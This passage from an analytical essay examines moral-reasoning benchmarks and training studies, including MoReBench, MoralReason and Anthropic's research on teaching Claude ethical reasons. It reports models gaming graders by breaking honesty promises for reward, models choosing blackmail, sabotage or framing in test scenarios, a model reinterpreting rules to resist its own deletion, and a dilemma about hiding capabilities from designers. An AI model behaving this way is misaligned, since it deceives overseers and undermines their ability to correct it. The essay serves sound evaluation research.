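The corrected scores therefore mostly measure brevity. *MoReBench* reports that smaller models often had the best uncorrected scores in their families, but that the largest model led in four of the five families after correction. In the fifth, Gemini 2.5, the mid-sized model led. Within all five families, models with shorter traces always ranked higher after correction.

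A gentler correction is to fit a straight line to the 14 models' scores and lengths, then use its slope to adjust each score to the average length. In the published figures for traces, each extra 1,000 characters goes with about 3 more points. The last column of the table uses this line.

| Model | Score | Characters | Divided by length | Adjusted with the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 | 67.5 |
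| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 40.0 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 13.3 | 36.4 |

GPT-5 stays ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, but by about 2 points instead of 10. Fourteen models are too few to estimate the line's slope with any confidence, and the correlation between length and score is only 0.33. For final answers the correlation is 0.75, but this is largely due to the two Claude models, which wrote by far the shortest final answers and got the lowest scores. Without them, it falls to 0.12.

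So the comparison between models doesn't show how much length matters, because a model that writes little may also have thought of less and deserve a lower score. Researchers could learn more by having one model answer the same dilemmas at several lengths.

*MoReBench* also compares its scores with users' preferences between chatbots and with tests of general reasoning, mathematics and programming. For traces, the correlations lie between −0.25 and 0.22, and the paper concludes that these abilities don't predict moral reasoning. That is too confident for 14 models, because a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Even a model's own trace was a poor guide to its final answer, with a correlation of 0.21 before correcting for length. (The traces of commercial models were often summaries, which may have weakened the link.)

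### Scoring the reasons or the verdict

One argument for scoring reasons instead of conclusions is that thoughtful people will disagree about whether the climb is right, so marking one conclusion wrong would mostly reward agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. They can more easily agree that anyone deciding should consider the danger to the other climbers.

A reader can also check written reasons for omissions. In one *MoReBench* dilemma, an AI system could get its counselling chatbots approved by hiding from its designers how sophisticated the chatbots are. Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace discussed the designers' trust at length but didn't mention the patients who would rely on the chatbots. A reviewer who noticed this could ask the model to consider the patients and see whether its advice changed.

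The argument against scoring reasons is that it rewards an answer for mentioning considerations that may have had no effect on its verdict. *MoReBench* gives verdicts some weight by penalising harmful advice, such as leaving Alex behind. But harmful outcomes account for only 8% of its criteria, and an answer can lose those points and still score well.

Such scores therefore seem useful for finding what a model overlooks, but much less useful for showing that its decisions have improved. The student rating scale had the same problem.

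### When the score becomes a reward

The problem gets worse when a company uses such scores in reinforcement learning. In a common version of this training, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a model answers the bus question four times, and the grader awards one point for each affected party named.

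| Answer | Reward | Compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the route, one party named | 1 | −1.5 |
| Cut the route, four parties named | 4 | +1.5 |
| Keep the route, one party named | 1 | −1.5 |
| Keep the route, four parties named | 4 | +1.5 |

The training favours longer lists but neither cutting nor keeping the route. After enough rounds, the model will name four parties every time, and its verdicts may be no different from before. The quotas that Cooper and Velásquez's optimiser added to their prompt came from a similar incentive. If longer lists tended to come with better verdicts, the training would favour both, but this grader does nothing to make that happen.

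A model could also learn a broader habit of working out what the grader wants and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

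| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on the grader's apparent preference. The same trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations taken together, though its strength varied. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

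Højmark and colleagues didn't study lists of affected parties, but a model with this habit would presumably write a long list when it expects a grader to reward one, and might drop or ignore the list when it expects the grader to reward something else. If developers and graders both want lists, its answers will look exactly like those of a model that cares about the people listed.

Researchers could use the same method to test for this by training one copy of a model on documents implying that graders reward long lists of stakeholders, and another on documents implying that they reward brief answers. If the two copies wrote lists of different lengths but reached the same verdicts, the longer lists would mainly be a way to get higher grades.

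### Training on written reasons

Some researchers train models on moral reasons in the hope of improving their choices in new situations. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to follow one ethical theory at a time. They rewarded both its choice and its vocabulary:

reward = points for the choice + 0.3 for each keyword of the theory used, up to 2

The choice earned 3 points if it matched the theory, −1 if it didn't and −3 if it was unclear. A matching choice with no keywords got 3, while a mismatched choice with the maximum 2 points for keywords got only 1. An and Du argue that this prevents a model from learning the vocabulary without learning to make the matching choices. The scoring does give the choice more weight than the keywords, but a model that already makes the matching choice can still raise its reward from 3 to 5 by adding the right words.

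The model was trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others from the same collection. Its score for following utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964. In a separate run, its score for following deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then declined with further training. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement.

These numbers overstate the change in behaviour. An and Du turn the rates at which the model's choices match each theory into scores that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax that can greatly enlarge small gaps. For theory *f*, with a match rate of s,

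score = exp(s / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all three theories

where a smaller τ enlarges the gaps more. If τ were 0.1, a model that matched utilitarianism in 80% of cases, virtue ethics in 42% and deontology in 38% would score 0.964 for utilitarianism. They also report the best score reached during training on the same 50 test dilemmas, which favours lucky peaks.

The study suggests that a model can carry a trained pattern of choices over to new dilemmas. It can't show that the written reasons helped, because there was no run without the keyword reward. A higher score also doesn't mean better choices. In one dilemma, for example, another language model labelled killing a wounded enemy who can't currently fight as the "utilitarian" answer.

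In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. It did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 responses that resisted similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, they generated a new set of responses with an extra instruction about values, such as opposing deception and being open about uncertainty. They again kept only responses that resisted, and removed the instruction before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much text reduced it to about 1%.

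The model resisted in both sets of responses, so the difference must come from something else in the text. The results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 responses. But the researchers didn't report matching the responses for length, and the extra instruction could have changed the responses' tone as well as the reasons they gave.

The evidence on new situations comes from a third training set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The test is quite different, because there the model acts for itself. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set, in which the model resists temptation, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone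 but still misbehaved more than later models in situations far from its training.

Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its models should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. But rewriting can change what the advice recommends as well as the reasons it gives, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reasons than the one with resisted temptations.

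The Decoder reports a similar result from research on documents that teach models their developers' rules. Models applied what they learned to new situations better when the documents explained the values behind the rules than when they only listed the rules. Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers hadn't tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, and they studied only one kind of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, although that training was aimed at preventing harm.

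None of this isolates the effect of naming affected parties. Kutasov and colleagues tried extra instructions about honesty, transparency, social norms, uncertainty, unjust rules and deferring to people, but none about who would gain or lose. Some of the training advice names affected people. In one example, a power-grid engineer asks whether automated defences should be able to cut more of the network without human approval, and the reply mentions hospitals and vulnerable people during a heatwave. But in the two excerpts published to show the effect of the extra instruction, the response written without it has more about who could be harmed, while the better response, written with it, is mainly about deception and rules.

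A suitable experiment would train two copies of a model on separate sets of responses, matched in verdict and length. One set would explain each verdict by naming the people affected and what they stand to gain or lose, and the other would explain it by citing duties and rules. The researchers would then compare the two models' choices in new situations, hiding the explanations from whoever scores the choices.
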